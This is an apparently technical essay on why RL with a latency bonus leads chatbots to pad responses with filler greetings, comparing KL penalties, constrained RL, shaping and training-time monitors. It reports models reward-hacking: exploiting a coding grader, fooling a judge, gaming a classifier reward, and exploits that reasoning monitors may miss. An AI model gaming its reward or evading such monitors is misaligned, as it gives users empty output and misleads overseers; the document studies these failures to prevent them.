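A KL penalty does little to discourage habits that the reference model already has, such as stock greetings. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its responses with "Good question", the trained model does so every time, and nothing else changes. A formula in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) then gives a divergence of

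$$\ln\frac{1}{0.05} \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the greeting costs 0.03, and a timing bonus of 0.1 more than covers it. Rarer openers cost only a little more:

| How often the reference model uses the opener | Divergence if the trained model always uses it (nats) | Penalty at a weight of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
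| 50% | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Even a small bonus for early output increases filler. Under a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of filler by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the bonus. With $\beta$ at 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 raises filler from 5% of responses to about 51%. Keeping filler below 10% with a bonus of 0.1 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.13.

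A weight that large would also block useful learning. Suppose that better reasoning changes the probabilities at 500 tokens by 0.05 nats each, or 25 nats in total. The penalty is 0.25 at a weight of 0.01 but about 3.3 at a weight of 0.13, more than three times the reward for a right answer. Adding a greeting incurs only a small penalty because it affects one decision at the start of the response.

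*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar trade-off in coding tasks. Without a penalty, the model exploited a flaw in the grader in up to 49.8% of its responses. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this but kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, which penalises outputs that the model's default persona would rarely produce, kept more of the gain from RL. But it probably wouldn't penalise greetings, because a default assistant persona writes them often.

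GRPO can weaken the KL penalty further, because it usually rescales the rewards but not the penalty. When every answer in a group is right and only some have filler, the responses with filler get an advantage at least 2 points higher than the others, however small the bonus, while the penalty for always greeting is still 0.03.

### Paying once for a simple habit

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to filler. A language model played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The model had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole 256-token conversation.

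The teacher learned to send empty turns, which tended to produce empty replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty turns used much of the teacher's budget. After that, the reference model assigned a higher probability to silence, so each further empty turn used very little. A judge model preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 88.7%.

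Cohen and colleagues had first tried the more common approach, a fixed penalty for each token. Once the teacher found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything. They recommend monitoring the total divergence rather than the average per token. For a greeting followed by 500 tokens of reasoning, the average is about 0.006 nats per token, which looks negligible even if every response opens with filler.

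These results come from six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Filler could require an even smaller departure from the reference model, since that model already writes greetings, while a silent teacher is unusual.

### When theory favours the penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not very rare. A model can then raise its average reward without limit by producing enormously overrated responses on a small fraction of attempts, with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality keep rising.

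A timing bonus has a maximum, so it cannot produce the extreme scores that this failure needs. The favourable result doesn't apply either, because the bonus's errors depend on quality. It overrates a response precisely when the early text is useless. Filler succeeds by earning a modest bonus on nearly every response, so a proof about rare, enormous errors has little bearing on it.

Some developers no longer use the penalty at all. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that recent training recipes have dropped it for rewards based on fixed rules. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, favours models whose score barely changes when their parameters change slightly. They compared the methods on grade-school mathematics, using either a rule or a small judge model to check the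 answers:

| Training | 0.5B model, rule | 1.5B model, rule | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse when the larger model could fool the judge, but it reduced the smaller model's accuracy when a rule checked the answers. With no limit, the smaller model also focused too much on an easy reward for correct formatting. Gradient regularisation reduced this, so it could plausibly also keep a model from focusing too much on an easy timing reward.

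It might not work against filler, though. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a wrong solution if small changes barely affect its score. Filler may be such a solution, since replacing "Good question" with "Happy to help" doesn't change the timing bonus.

### A target instead of a reward for speed

A developer can also stop paying for speed beyond a certain point. With a target of $L$ tokens, the reward becomes

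$$R = C - \lambda \max(0,\; p - L)$$

where $C$ again marks a right answer and $p$ is the position of the first visible token. A response that meets the target pays no penalty, so being earlier earns nothing. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty of this shape for safety, which applies only when the expected harm exceeds a threshold.

The next table gives the GRPO advantages for four correct answers to the phone-plan question, with a target of 350 tokens. In the last column, the clock ignores a 10-token greeting and stops at the first useful text.

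| Response | No target, any text | Target, any text | Target, useful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, then full reasoning | +1.59 | +1.00 | −0.68 |
| Partial answer at token 301 | +0.12 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Silence for 500 tokens | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.53 |
| Silence for 500 tokens | −0.86 | −1.00 | −0.53 |

The target gives the partial answer the same score as filler. If one of the silent responses switches to filler, the partial answer still gets +0.58, whereas without a target it would get −0.47. But filler still scores higher than silence, and a model will usually find a greeting more easily than a partial answer. Filler is a bad choice only if the clock keeps running until useful text appears.

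Xu and colleagues' live translation model wrote meaningless tokens once they removed the floor on its lag score, which is some evidence for setting a target. But a target for a chatbot's time to first token (TTFT) is easier to meet than one for lag, because the chatbot can meet any TTFT target with a single greeting.

A target for the average wait can also be gamed. Suppose a model would normally reason for 500 tokens before showing anything, and the average must not exceed 300. The model can comply by opening 40% of its responses with filler, even if users wait as long as before for the other 60%.

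### Letting training set the weight

In constrained RL, the developer chooses a target, and training adjusts the weight on speed, $\lambda$, automatically. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this to a small model that wrote everyday dialogue. They first trained on each of two rewards separately and found the "proxy point" beyond which a higher reward went with worse results on other quality measures. The best stopping point for the two rewards together differed from the separate points. They then trained the model to reach those points without going past them.

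For a limit of $d$ tokens on the average wait $W$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[C] - \mu\,(W - d)$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is the price of each token of waiting, and training updates it by

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(W - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Suppose $d$ is 300 and $\eta$ is one millionth. An average wait of 500 tokens raises the price by 0.0002, and a wait of 250 lowers it by 0.00005. If the model starts greeting every user, the wait falls to zero and the price drops by 0.0003 at each update until it too reaches zero. Training then stops rewarding filler, but nothing removes the habit.

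The multipliers have to adjust quickly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented this approach and found that the original way of bounding the multipliers kept them high for too long after the model had met its constraints. With a latency target, such a delay would keep rewarding the model for getting faster after it had already met the target.

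Ordinary GRPO causes a worse problem, because lowering the multiplier on lateness has almost no effect in groups where every answer is right. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by normalising each part of the reward separately, as GDPO does, before applying the multipliers. If the multiplier on lateness has fallen to 0.01, filler's advantage of +1.00 in the table becomes +0.01.

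They showed the problem in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting two kinds of violation to 1%. With ordinary normalisation, training pushed both rates close to zero and kept them there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards the limit. For a chatbot, the first pattern would mean waits far below the target.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models to give short answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint. The results for their largest model were:

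| Training | Average length (tokens) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 127 | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, ordinary normalisation | 120 | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 257 | 88.7% |
| Constrained PPO, a method with a second model that predicts rewards | 328 | 89.1% |

A constraint on correctness can therefore protect accuracy from an easy goal such as brevity. It would discourage early guesses for the same reason, but not filler, because filler doesn't make the answer wrong. A developer could separately limit the share of responses that open with filler, but that limit would be only as reliable as the filler detector.

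A timing target for the whole answer avoids greetings. *Interoception* (Singh, 2026), a student project for a Stanford course, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with time budgets of 1 to 40 seconds. Only a submitted answer stopped the clock, and any answer within the budget earned the full timing bonus. With a bonus of 0.30, the model did not rush, using about 90% of its budget on average, but it solved only 17% of the puzzles. With a bonus of 0.15, it solved 50% but ignored the budget.

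Singh also tried to preserve good timing with a KL penalty. The model first learned to match its time to the budget, with a correlation of 0.90. When further training rewarded only right answers, the correlation fell to about zero at every penalty weight up to 0.1. This is weak evidence because each setting was run only once. Singh left constrained RL for future work.

### Potential-based shaping

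Developers sometimes add small intermediate rewards to help a system learn, but these can backfire. One agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop. A chatbot could similarly collect a bonus each time it writes "Still checking".

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. Let $s$ be the current state, which for a language model is the prompt and everything written so far, and let $s'$ be the next state. The developer chooses any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number. The added reward is

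$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. The theorem holds that adding $F$ never changes which policies are best. The form is also necessary if the developer knows nothing more about the task, because any other added reward would change the best policy in some tasks. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero.

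The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma$ at 1. Over three steps, the added rewards are

$$\big[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The middle terms cancel. Suppose the potential is 0 before the user has seen any text, 0.1 from then until the response ends, and 0 afterward.

| Step | Response with a greeting | Added reward | Silent response | Added reward |
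|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greeting | +0.1 | Hidden reasoning | 0 |
| 2 | Hidden reasoning | 0 | Hidden reasoning | 0 |
| 3 | Answer, then end | −0.1 | Answer, then end | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

The greeting earns 0.1 and then loses it. An early partial answer would also lose whatever it earned, so shaping cannot create a real preference for speed. Making early help worth more overall would change which policy is best, which the theorem rules out. If a developer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, the shaping becomes an ordinary bonus for early text again.

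Shaping can still speed up learning in methods that give credit to individual steps, because a useful step is rewarded immediately rather than after the final answer. But standard GRPO gives one score to the whole response, and the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes them. A preference for speed has to come from the main reward, for example by making a right answer worth less the later it arrives. A greeting would then lower the score slightly, because it delays the answer.

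### Watching for filler during training

If the reward still favours filler, a developer can try to notice this early and stop training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, and a second model, trained on its labels, supplied the reward. Comparing the two models' scores showed when a higher training reward stopped meaning better responses. For timing, a developer could compare the waiting time with a content check that training never uses. If waits keep falling while the share of useful early text stays flat, the model is probably writing filler.

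Checking for new kinds of filler by reading responses takes little effort. If 5% of responses open with a new kind, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 300.

The check has to stay out of the reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, another Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) built a simple classifier that predicted from a small model's internal state whether its answer was right. The classifier was highly accurate until they used it as the reward, and then real accuracy fell by about 25 points. Multiplying the classifier's score by an exact check of the answer blocked the gaming, but for a timing score this would be another outcome gate.

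Early stopping works poorly when a reward has several parts. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that each part may stop being a good guide at a different time. A model could learn to greet users within a few updates but need hundreds more to improve its reasoning. Stopping at the first sign of filler would then lose most of the accuracy gain, so the developer would do better to fix the reward and restart.

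Averages can also hide losses on hard questions. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics without a limit, its accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest group of questions but rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest. Filler may be just as uneven, since the silences to fill are longest on hard questions, so it makes sense to track it separately by difficulty.

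Some researchers look for warning signs during training. In the runs where a model fooled a judge, Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient, the signal that updates the model, grew as the hacking began. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Restricting updates to directions seen in clean training delayed the hacking. Neither group tested whether these signs appear when a model starts writing filler, which may need only a small change to its first few tokens.

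EleutherAI, a research group, tried to predict hacking while it was still too rare to observe. They trained a copy of a model on exploits for coding tests, took the opening words of the copy's reasoning, and had the original model continue from them. They weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the original model was to write those opening words itself. At the first checkpoint, they estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, but the true rate was about three in ten thousand.

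The trend was more useful than the level. By the second cutoff EleutherAI tested, early in training, the trend perfectly separated the cases where exploits later became common from those where they did not. EleutherAI considers this test too easy because it mostly compared a model trained on exploits with models trained on other data. The models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not RL.

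They found that 62.5% of the exploits at an early checkpoint followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% later. The first exploits seemed accidental. A model can likewise start writing filler without reasoning about the timing score, so a monitor that searches hidden reasoning for signs of gaming could miss it. Counting filler in the visible text is simpler, and greetings are usually common enough to count from the start.

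| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Large or unusual changes in behaviour | Stock phrases the reference model already uses |
| Gradient regularisation | Some over-focus on easy rewards, in tests on formatting | Possibly filler, if many phrases score equally well |
| Latency target | Any gain from being faster than necessary | A greeting that meets the target, if any text stops the clock |
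| Constrained RL | A badly chosen fixed weight for speed; early guesses, if correctness is a constraint | Filler before right answers, unless a separate constraint covers it |
| Potential-based shaping | Any change in which policy is best, so it adds no incentive for filler | Filler that another part of the reward encourages; it also cannot reward speed |
| Content checks outside the reward, with early stopping | Long training runs on a score that no longer tracks useful text | Filler the check cannot recognise, or that appears before accuracy has improved |
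| Warning signs inside training | Possibly some hacking before it becomes common | Unknown for filler, which nobody has tested |
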